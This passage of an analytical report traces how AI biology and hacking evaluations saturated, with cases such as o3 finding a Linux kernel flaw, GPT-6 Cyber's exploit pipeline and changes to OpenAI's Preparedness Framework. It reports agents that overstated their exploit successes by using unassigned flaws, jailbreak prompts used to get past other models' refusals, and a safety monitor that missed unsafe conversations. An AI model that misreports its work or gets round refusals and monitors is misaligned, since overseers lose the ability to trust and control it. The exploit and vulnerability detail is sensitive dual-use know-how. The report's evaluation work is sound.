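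| o1, December 2024 | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 12 | 53% | 16% | 2% |
| Deep research, February 2025 | 12 | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| o3, April 2025 | 12 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

The finished o1 did no better than o1-preview, and OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview following instructions better. It attributed o3's higher scores to better tool use and the ability to make use of long runs.

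The scores in this series aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI changed the number of attempts, tool limits and task set after GPT-4o and updated its method again in December. For deep research and o3, OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If that means picking the best 12 of the 16 runs, one success in 16 was enough to count a challenge as solved. A model with a 5% chance per attempt would then score 56%, instead of the 46% expected from 12 attempts. This affects deep research and o3 equally, but it may inflate both scores relative to o1's.

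The retest of o1-preview gives a rough idea of how much such changes matter. Its professional score changed by about 9 points, and its collegiate score, which comes from a much smaller set, changed by 25. The rise on professional challenges from 13% for o1 to 59% for o3 is far too large for such changes to explain.

Between deep research and o3, scores rose by 7 points on the high-school challenges, 13 on the collegiate ones and 12 on the professional ones. The ratio of solved to unsolved challenges rose by a similar factor at each level, about 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6 respectively. The smaller point gain on the high-school challenges is therefore consistent with scores nearing the maximum and doesn't imply that progress slowed.

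The floor is a bigger problem for judging whether there was a step change, because GPT-4o solved only 1% of the professional challenges. The score rose 15 percentage points from GPT-4o to the retested o1-preview and another 43 to o3, so most of the gain in points came after reasoning models had arrived. But the ratio of solved to unsolved challenges grew more in the first step, about 19-fold compared with less than 8-fold in the second. That result is fragile, since GPT-4o's 1% probably represents only one or two challenges. If it had scored 2%, the ratio would have grown about 9-fold in the first step, close to the growth in the second. The scores rose greatly over eight months, but they can't establish when the biggest jump came.

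By April, models were near the maximum score only on the high-school challenges, which OpenAI didn't use to set ratings. o3 still failed 41% of the professional challenges, and OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for not rating the model high. Deep research had already passed the indicator for medium in February, so the set no longer supported a low rating.

### Biology tests that ran out

In biology the tests ran out sooner, and a chat model was the first to pass two of them.

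| Test | Comparison figure | First model above it | Model's result published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Median expert, 57% | GPT-4o, 69% | August 2024 |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | Experts with internet search, about 79% | o1-preview, 81% | September 2024 |
| Virology troubleshooting, single choice | Human average, 40% | GPT-4o, about 41% | December 2024 |
| BioLP-bench | Expert average, 38.4% | o3-mini | February 2025 |
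| Long questions on making a weapon | About 20% on each of five stages | Deep research | February 2025 |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | Median expert, 42% | One research version of o3, 43% | April 2025 |

Reasoning training did not saturate the two tests that GPT-4o passed. Those tests could never show that a model was less useful than an expert.

WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, isn't in the table because OpenAI gave no expert score for it. It had stopped telling models apart. OpenAI reported 86% for both o1 and o3-mini and 90% for deep research, and GPT-4.5 scored 85% the same week. Those models' scores differed widely on other tests. OpenAI left both WMDP and BioLP-bench out of its biology results for o3.

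Knowledge questions of this kind can also rank models misleadingly. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four open models on WMDP's hacking questions and on the 40 Cybench challenges. Llama 4 Maverick, a chat model, scored highest on the questions, with 70.5%, but solved the fewest challenges, seven. gpt-oss solved the most, eleven, despite scoring lowest on the questions, with 61.4%. The gap of four challenges could be luck, and gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting a challenge.

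The long questions about making a biological weapon stopped being useful for comparing models with experts while scores were still well below full marks. In April OpenAI wrote that the test "is reaching saturation", but a model can pass the 20% mark on every stage and still get most of the questions wrong. Four months later, the mark no longer separated OpenAI's models from some other developers' models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and two other Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, also seemed able to put together the relevant information for all five stages without browsing, once OpenAI had used jailbreak prompts to get around their refusals.

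The grader may also have limited the test. OpenAI was still using o1-preview to mark these answers in August 2025. A weaker model can check a stronger one's work against a detailed marking scheme, but it may miss merits or errors that the scheme doesn't mention.

### How the answer format changes the result

The 108 ProtocolQA questions show most clearly how multiple choice affects scores, because OpenAI used them in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. o1-preview narrowly led the experts on the multiple-choice version. When OpenAI asked for short written answers instead, the experts' score fell by about 37 points and o1-preview's fell by well over 50, to roughly 24%, which left the model clearly behind.

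The model's score dropped partly because OpenAI took the most common of 32 answers in the multiple-choice version, which tends to raise a score and is hard to do with free text. The two groups of experts were also different people. But the gap is wide enough that the options probably helped the model more than the scientists. A model that can't work out what went wrong may still be able to rule out three implausible options.

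As of April 2025, nearly every version of o3 and o4-mini still scored below the median expert on the test with written answers. Every model OpenAI tested scored above the human average on the single-choice version of SecureBio's virology questions. Both tests ask what went wrong in an experiment, but their results give opposite impressions of how the models compare with people.

Asking for all the correct options makes a test harder without requiring anyone to grade written answers. On a hypothetical question with five statements, any of which may be true, random guessing gets all five right about 3% of the time, compared with 20% on a question with one correct option out of five. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right 33% of the time (0.8⁵), while a model with 90% accuracy per statement does so 59% of the time. A moderate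 improvement in knowledge nearly doubles the score, so the test can distinguish good models from very good ones for longer.

### Replacement tests in biology

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test uses this stricter format. It has 322 practical questions, some with images, on topics such as isolating viruses, growing tissue cultures and finding out why an experiment failed. SecureBio chose methods that could be used for both research and misuse, and excluded general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. OpenAI's 350 single-choice questions probably came from the same collection. SecureBio compares models with specialists, who often answer only some of the questions.

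In April 2026 SecureBio gave the test to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. The model outscored every specialist who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done but no earlier OpenAI model had. The comparison with people therefore stayed useful for about 16 months after OpenAI first used SecureBio's virology questions in December 2024, much longer than it had in the single-choice version. The test can still rank models, since even the best one gets nearly half the questions wrong.

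SecureBio's newer tests did not buy much time on this count. It built one on molecular biology and another on especially worrying human pathogens, and GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% and 64.7% on them. On World Class Bio, 96 open questions about knowledge that only a handful of leading experts have, it scored 53.2%. Earlier OpenAI models had already outperformed the specialists on all three. (On World Class Bio one specialist did beat GPT-5.5, after answering two questions.)

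Refusals now make some of these scores hard to compare. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen questions and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. If those few were milder questions, they may also have been easier.

OpenAI's own replacement was TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished protocols that scientists wrote from experience. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), scientists who started from a published procedure had to change at least several steps significantly. They then introduced subtle or realistic mistakes, such as homogenising a sample badly, and described the failed result. The mistakes in ProtocolQA are glaring by comparison. TroubleshootingBench has only 156 questions, so a difference of a few points between two models could still be chance.

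OpenAI was still using TroubleshootingBench, the short-answer ProtocolQA questions and the tacit knowledge test in June 2026, but their role had changed. It already treated GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology, as high risk in this area, so it now needed tests that could show the model was below critical rather than below high.

OpenAI turned from troubleshooting tests to design tests. In one, the model sees five candidate proteins that standard software rates as good binders and must pick the only one that bound its target in the laboratory. In another, it designs DNA sequences to bind proteins that control genes, competing against a free design program. OpenAI set the threshold for concern at winning 80% of those contests, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 won far fewer. A test like this can still support a claim about risk from sophisticated design work, but it provides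 little evidence about novices.

### Harder hacking tests

Hacking tests lost their usefulness faster. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November. In April, o3 had solved 59% of an older set of professional-level challenges. GPT-5 succeeded o3, so its lower score suggests that the newer challenges were harder or the scoring was stricter, and the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

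In three months, models went from failing most of the new test's challenges to solving most of them. The ratio of solved to unsolved challenges grew more than eightfold, a little more than between o1-preview and o3 on the older set, though the comparison is rough because the tests differ. But GPT-5 could already reason at length, so a rise this large doesn't require a move from chat models to reasoning models. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that newer models can work on their own for longer.

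Cyber ranges were meant to be closer to real attacks. OpenAI ran its first one with o3. The main scenario imitated the network of a small online retailer. Starting from one machine, the model had to get through two servers to reach sensitive files in cloud storage, without knowing in advance where the weaknesses were. The hard part was exploring the network and putting the steps in the right order, since no single step was new or especially difficult.

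OpenAI ran the scenario three ways, giving the model only the goal, a rough plan, or part of the code for a solution, and recorded how far it got each time. o3 succeeded only when given the code. This design can show improvement before a model is able to succeed unaided, which avoids the floor effect that made the early capture-the-flag scores so uninformative.

Meta used a similar method for its May 2026 report, on ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. When a model failed a step, Meta supplied the result and let it try the next step. None of the four open models took over a machine, so a plain pass rate would have been zero for all of them, but on average they completed between 41% and 54% of the steps.

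The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had a larger cyber range that simulated a 32-step attack on a company. No model completed it until Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in three of ten runs in spring 2026. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

Three successes in ten runs understates what an attacker could do, because an attacker can try again. At a 30% chance per run, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of at least one success, and at 20% the chance is still 89%. Once any model could finish the range, it was therefore of little use for ruling out a full attack on a network of this kind. It was also poor at ranking the two models, since ten runs are too few to distinguish 30% from 20%.

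Tests on harder targets could still rule out some capabilities for a while. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* that its models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out whole attacks on hardened targets by themselves. It rated them below critical for hacking.

### What a written test can rule out

An old objection to all the biology tests is that they leave out hands-on skill. A question about a failed experiment clearly describes the procedure and the result. A novice would first have to notice that something had gone wrong and describe it accurately, and might then make mistakes in the lab even with correct advice. On this view, high scores are weak evidence of danger, and using harder questions doesn't help.

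The objection is right about high scores but is weaker for low ones. By Righetti's standard, evaluators can rule out a model's ability to coach a novice if the model clearly fails a test that is clearly easier than that. Written tests were therefore useful for as long as models did badly on them.

OpenAI points out in the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 that a single weak step can hold back a whole project, so one low score may matter even when the others are high. If a project has five steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole project has a 59% chance, but if one step falls to 10%, the project's chance drops below 7%. However, someone who can see that a step has failed may try again, in which case a low success rate uses up time and materials but doesn't stop the project.

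Ruling out a risk requires an upper bound on what a model can do, but OpenAI has repeatedly described its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, tools or training might bring out more. A low score can therefore rule out a risk only if it falls short of the dangerous level by more than better testing could plausibly add. The retest of o1-preview suggests that this margin has to be wide for hacking.

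On the short-answer ProtocolQA questions, o1 scored 24%, well below the median expert's 42%. By April 2025, a research version of o3 had closed that gap. From then on, developers needed evidence from trials with people to claim that a model couldn't help novices in the laboratory.

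## May 2025: o3 finds a Linux kernel vulnerability

On 22 May 2025, about a month after o3's release, the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan published *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*. It described how o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In a capture-the-flag challenge, by contrast, someone has planted the flaw and knows the answer.

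### The flaw

Heelan had been checking ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. He had already found one flaw there by hand, CVE-2025-37778, and wanted to know whether o3 could find it too. During that test, o3 found the new flaw.

Both are use-after-free flaws. A program reserves a piece of memory to store data, keeps its address, and frees the memory when it has finished. If another part of the program then uses the old address, it reads or changes memory that may now contain something else. This can cause a crash or, in bad cases, let an attacker take control of the machine.

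The flaw Heelan had found by hand is in the login code, where the server frees its record of a user and can then keep using it. He thought he could explain the whole code path to a colleague in ten minutes. The new flaw is in the logoff code and requires two network connections to be active at once in the same logged-in session, which SMB allows. When one connection logs off, the server frees the user record, even though it may still need the record to handle a request from the other connection.

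Finding the flaw requires realising that a second connection can be using the same record and that the logoff code doesn't wait for it. The logoff code looks careful when read by itself, because it waits for unfinished requests on its own connection and erases the address after freeing the memory. As far as Heelan knew, nobody had publicly discussed a language model finding a flaw of that nature before. The official vulnerability entry, which the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE reproduces, describes the same problem and links to fixes in the kernel's code.

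### The experiment

Heelan used no agent program and gave o3 no tools, although OpenAI had promoted the model for combining reasoning with full tool access. Each run was a single request containing about 3,300 lines of code: the login handler, the functions it calls, down to three levels, and the code that receives and sorts incoming requests. In the prompt, Heelan explained what ksmbd does and told the model to look for use-after-free flaws. Heelan also told it to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm, but hadn't tested whether this helped.

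He ran the same request 100 times with each of three models. He then ran o3 another 100 times on the code for every SMB command at once, about 12,000 lines.

| Model | Code supplied | Runs that found the known flaw | Runs that reported no flaw | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 | 66 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 | – | – |
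| o3 | 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 | – | – |

The three figures for o3 in the first row add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off. If the hits and misses are right, there were 26 false alarms.

The drop from eight hits to one is larger than chance would usually produce. Heelan came across the report of the new flaw while reading the output of the other runs on the larger file.

Heelan described o3 as two to three times better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this test, but the numbers are too small to establish that. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least as wide as eight to three about one time in five. The gap between o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much harder to attribute to chance, since equally good models would produce it less than one time in 100.

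Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a chat model, so this is some evidence that reasoning models are better at finding such flaws. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers one flaw, and the two models come from different developers and differ in more than reasoning training. Heelan's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have helped isolate the effect of reasoning, but he didn't say whether he had its long reasoning switched on.

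### What an 8% hit rate means in practice

At eight hits in 100 runs, a user needs 12.5 runs on average to get the first correct report, and would also get about 3.5 false alarms (28 / 8) in those runs. For a 95% chance of at least one correct report, the user would need 36 runs, because 0.92³⁶ is about 0.05, and would have about ten false alarms to check. That is a modest amount of work for an expert, and it may be less if several runs make the same mistake, since the expert has to dismiss it only once.

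These figures assume that the code contains a flaw. If only one in ten pieces of code of this size does, and the model raises false alarms equally often on all of them, then 125 runs spread evenly over ten pieces (12.5 each) would produce, on average, one correct report and 35 false alarms. A run that reports no flaw also gives little reassurance, since o3 reported none in about two-thirds of its runs on code that had one.

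Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50 on the larger file. If all the noise were false alarms and each took 20 minutes to dismiss, one true finding would require nearly 17 hours of checking. He gave no breakdown for the larger file, so the ratio may include runs that reported nothing and took no time to check. He doubted that he would have read every report carefully enough to notice the useful ones.

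### How much the case shows

Finding the new flaw is good evidence of real ability in one respect. o3 can't have memorised the answer, because nobody had published it, and couldn't have looked it up, because it had no web access. The main doubt about hacking scores from models that browse, that they may have found the answers online, therefore doesn't apply here.

o3's report also corrected the expert. Heelan had proposed to fix the flaw in the login code by erasing the address after freeing the memory. The report on the logoff code made him see that this wasn't enough, because a second connection could use the record in the short interval before the address was erased. When he went back to o3's earlier reports on the login flaw, some made the same mistake as he had and others avoided it.

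But Heelan did much of the work. He chose ksmbd, knew it had contained at least one such flaw, and named the type of flaw to look for. The new flaw involves the same user record as the old one. He also recognised the correct report among many wrong ones, which a novice probably couldn't have done. He had found other flaws in ksmbd that he planned to use as tests, but he reported this one first, so the case is not typical of o3's performance. He gave no results for the Claude models on the larger file, so it is unclear whether they would have found the new flaw too.

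According to o3's report, the flaw could let an attacker run code inside the kernel, but Heelan did not describe a working exploit. Turning a flaw that depends on timing into a reliable attack on a protected machine is a separate task, and often harder than finding the flaw.

The case is therefore compatible with OpenAI's April decision to rate o3 below high for hacking. By the 2023 definitions, Heelan's result is closer to medium, which covered speeding up skilled operators, than to high. He wrote that models could now make expert researchers "significantly more efficient and effective". That is one expert's opinion, and he didn't time himself with and without o3, but it concerns the kind of help that OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges could not measure.

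### Systems that check their own findings

o3 was not the first language model to find a real flaw. Google announced in November 2024 that its Big Sleep agent had found one in SQLite, a widely used database engine. That was before Google had released a reasoning model, so a chat model with suitable tools could already do some of this work.

Much of the later progress came from software that checks the model's findings. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* described one such system, an agent built on GPT-5. It first analyses how someone might attack a project, then scans the code for flaws. It tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment and then drafts a fix for a person to review.

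The third stage can cut false alarms without any change in the model. Suppose an automatic check passes 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones. If there were 50 false alarms for every true report, the check would reduce that to about 2.8, which a person could easily work with. However, the check depends on the model's ability to write a program that triggers the flaw, so a weak model gains less from the same system.

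In spring 2026 Anthropic reported similar results from Mythos Preview. It used its own agent software to run the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. The most serious flaw the model found allowed an attacker to make a machine unavailable. The runs also produced several dozen other findings. As in Heelan's experiment, it took many runs to get a small number of important results.

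AI Beat (2026), a small news site, reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini used Claude to find a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since March 2003. It says he had five confirmed fixes in the kernel, including one in ksmbd. It also says Claude produced a working remote exploit for FreeBSD, another operating system, which is more than Heelan had shown o3 could do.

Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, according to Axios. By May, Schneier considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws (*OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

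### GPT-6 Cyber on Linux and Firefox

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI ran its largest published search for flaws in the Linux kernel. It used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-6 Astra with extra security training, which it rates critical for hacking ability. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, dated 4 November, reports 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user gain full control of a machine. An attacker would need some access to the machine first, whereas Heelan's two flaws were in code that a remote client can reach.

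Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the numbers for each stage:

1. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the kernel. With more than 40 million lines in total, that is roughly 2.8 million lines.
2. A second group read this code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
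3. A third group tried to trigger each one in a virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724, or 75%, in 30 hours.
4. Other agents attacked machines with standard protections and produced 1,169 working exploits that gave full control. Several exploits used the same flaw, which left 948 distinct flaws.

The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. Agents wrote a fix for each one, and people reviewed the exploits and fixes before OpenAI sent anything to the kernel's maintainers.

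The first stage selected the code, which Heelan had done by hand, and the second did the job he had given to o3. False alarms were also much rarer. Even if every candidate the agents failed to reproduce was a false alarm, there was about one false alarm for every three real flaws. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* attributes just 3% of the unreproduced findings to faulty analysis by the model. Heelan had 3.5 false alarms per correct report on a small piece of code and perhaps 50 on a larger one. However, his figures come from single requests without tools, while OpenAI's agents could explore the code over many steps.

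The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. By the time OpenAI finished its analysis, kernel developers had already fixed 61 of the other 360, and people were publicly discussing the remaining 299. Those 360 are still evidence of the model's ability if it found them independently, but they are weaker evidence than unpublished flaws.

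The agents' claims of success weren't fully reliable either. In an early run they claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had used an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. Those 20 were still real attacks, so the error inflated the count of exploited flaws more than it exaggerated the danger. OpenAI then added an independent check.

OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber on the Firefox browser and found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, classified as high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said the company had already strengthened the browser with the help of several generations of AI models. These findings are better evidence than an AI developer's own score, because Mozilla judged the flaws and has released fixes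 for many of them.

The rest has less outside confirmation, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited so far. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, was cautious about AI's wider effect on it in an update on 8 November. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes him as writing that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true".

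### Gains from the model and from the system

In June, five months before the November report, OpenAI published findings that included 24 working Linux exploits of this type, according to The Hacker News (2026). TechRadar credits them to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier security model. The November total of 948 is about 40 times as high, but by then OpenAI had changed the model, the system and probably the amount of computation.

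A better comparison comes from ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). On the same testing system, OpenAI's earlier general model GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 kernel flaws, compared with 948 for GPT-6 Cyber. This allows a rough division of the 40-fold increase:

948 / 24 = (948 / 166) × (166 / 24) ≈ 5.7 × 6.9

The factor of 5.7 is the better estimate of what the newer model contributed. It may still be too high if GPT-5.6 Sol refused some of the work or had a smaller budget. The factor of 6.9 covers everything else that changed after June, including the system, the spending and the difference between GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's August results fall in between. According to The Hacker News, they included over 400 flaws in an unnamed operating system kernel. Those flaws could lead to greater access, but they aren't the same as working exploits.

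Tests on fixed sets of tasks also show gains from the model. On ExploitGym, which gives the model a specified flaw and asks it to attack a remote target, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%. Because the model does not have to find the flaw, the test measures exploitation more directly than the kernel run did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside company Irregular, describes tests on real software carried out with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, so part of the advance was already in the general model.

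The system matters most when someone can check a result automatically. If a flaw crashes a virtual machine, the crash confirms it, so a developer can get more findings by paying for more runs. The limit is then the model's ability to find the flaw at least occasionally and to write a working test. Better models improved both abilities, but all the OpenAI models in the 2026 comparisons can reason at length, so those comparisons can't separate the effect of reasoning training from that of scale or specialised security training. Heelan's small test against Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes closer to doing so.

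## April to August 2025: from medium to high

On 15 April 2025, the day before it published the risk results for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI replaced the framework it had used for all its earlier ratings. The new version had no medium level. Over the next four months, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model under stricter biological safeguards for the first time, although neither company said it had shown that its model could help a novice make a weapon.

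### The second Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, high and critical. A high capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A critical capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI may release a model that reaches the high level only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches the critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified those safeguards.

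| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can make a threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
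| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each OpenAI researcher in 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI compares every model with the tools of 2021. If it instead used the tools available on each model's release day, the baseline would include earlier chatbots, and many small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold.

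The biology threshold also rose in one respect. Under the first version, a model was rated high if it let an expert develop any novel threat. Under the second, the threat must be highly dangerous, and the model is then rated critical. Helping an expert develop a less dangerous novel threat no longer triggers a rating.

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Self-improvement was the only part of the old autonomy category that met this standard. Long-range autonomy, self-replication, and nuclear and radiological threats became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse instead.

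OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also cites advances in reasoning as a reason to change how the company tests its models. These advances let OpenAI improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests it could run just as often. It planned to run automated tests on every covered model and to check those tests against slower studies, such as laboratory trials. This is evidence that reasoning training sped up releases, but not that any one model was much more dangerous than those before it.

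OpenAI also stopped estimating the risk left after safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now called flawed. A safeguarded model can score 0% by refusing to answer, as the deep research model had on some biology tests, and that score is poor evidence of what a user could get by getting around the refusals.

### What disappeared with "medium"

OpenAI wrote that it had dropped the low and medium levels because they were "not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This is accurate, since a move from low to medium had never blocked a release. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that the new version encourages OpenAI to deploy models with medium capabilities for severe harm without additional safeguards. But its example is o1, which OpenAI released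 under the first version, so the objection applies to both versions.

The revision removed information. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low and o1-preview medium in biology, but on the new scale both would "not reach high". In hacking, the old medium level covered models that made human operators much faster, but no level in the new version does. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that AI might give hackers an enormous boost before it automates their work. Heelan got this kind of help a month later, when using o3 on the Linux kernel.

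The post also criticized the biology threshold for not specifying whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to be rated high. If 10,000 novices tried, that would be the difference between one success and 10,000. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found that AI safety experts disagreed about the changes. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be troubling if companies lowered the priority of a risk just as their systems were approaching it. OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion fits that worry, because GPT-4.5 had set a record on one of the company's persuasion tests in February. But OpenAI kept biology, the category where its models were closest to the high threshold. An outside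 safety researcher, who asked not to be named, thought that persuasion was hard to test before release and that usage rules were a reasonable way to handle it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. OpenAI still plans to test versions that rarely refuse, and to fine-tune them if it will release the weights. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had ignored its earlier promise to fine-tune models for particular misuses, so dropping the requirement may change little in practice.

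The sharpest criticism concerned a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high or critical model without comparable ones. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, called it a race to the bottom. OpenAI's conditions require it to confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition is weak by itself, because a company can cut its safeguards heavily and still be more protective than a very careless rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the promise to announce any change but doubted that OpenAI would stay more protective.

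### o3 and o4-mini stay below high

The Safety Advisory Group decided that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached high in any tracked category. OpenAI wrote that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which was its old definition of medium. It repeated that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices and expected them to cross the threshold soon.

The rating required no new safeguards, but OpenAI added a reasoning model that monitors answers and can block dangerous ones about biology. Testers had flagged 309 unsafe conversations in about 1,000 hours of work, and the monitor missed four of them in a simulation. The simulation didn't cover users who change tactics after a block.

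In tests of AI self-improvement, o3 reproduced 44% of a set of code changes by OpenAI's employees, a test on which o3-mini had scored zero. But o3 scored 18% on PaperBench, which tests whether a model can replicate published AI research from scratch, below o1's 23%. OpenAI considered the coding tasks much simpler than the work of a competent research assistant.

To assess hacking, OpenAI relied partly on its new cyber range, which had two scenarios. The realistic one was the online retailer's network, and the other had two machines and a simpler attack path. OpenAI tested each model with three levels of help: the goal alone, a rough plan, or part of the code for a solution. At each level, it ran the model 30 times on the retailer's network and 16 times on the simpler scenario.

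No model solved either scenario with the goal alone or with the plan. With the code, o3 and o4-mini solved both fairly reliably. Even with it, earlier models struggled with the retailer's network and did not always read the code properly, although o1 and o3-mini could solve the simpler scenario. OpenAI attributed the improvement to better tool use and instruction following. Weaknesses in these two areas had held back the first reasoning models in autonomous tasks.

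Thirty failures don't rule out occasional success, since a model with a 5% chance of success per run would fail all 30 independent runs 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). How far the models got is better evidence. On the retailer's network, they didn't get far when given only the goal, and when given the plan they got stuck trying to run their own code on the web server. o4-mini came closer on the simpler scenario, where it reached every intermediate step unaided but failed to carry out the final exploit.

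Pattern Labs, an AI security company, tested both models on its own challenges.

| Pattern Labs result | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium-difficulty challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Average success at evading detection | 51% | 51% |
| Average success at simulated network attacks | 29% | 25% |
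| Average success at finding and exploiting flaws | 29% | 34% |

Each model solved 23 of the 36 challenges. With only four hard challenges, a model able to solve 30% of such challenges would still fail all four about a quarter of the time. Pattern Labs also saw o3 treat minor setbacks as serious failures and abandon its whole strategy. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. That conclusion bears more directly on the old medium level than OpenAI's own tests did, though Pattern Labs based it on what the models did on their own.

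### Anthropic activates ASL-3

In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, although it had "not yet determined" that the model required this level of protection. Its policy requires the higher standard unless Anthropic has evidence that a model is sufficiently far below the capability threshold.

ASL-2 had involved training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers, and its added limits on use focus narrowly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

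Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, probing by experts, virology tasks and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, among other tests. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that ASL-3 is meant to guard against. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, gave the most specific evidence in *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the model performed significantly better than both Google search and earlier models in the trials, which biosecurity experts graded. In February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than the chat model before it. Anthropic later described the decision to apply ASL-3 as precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific or technical background.

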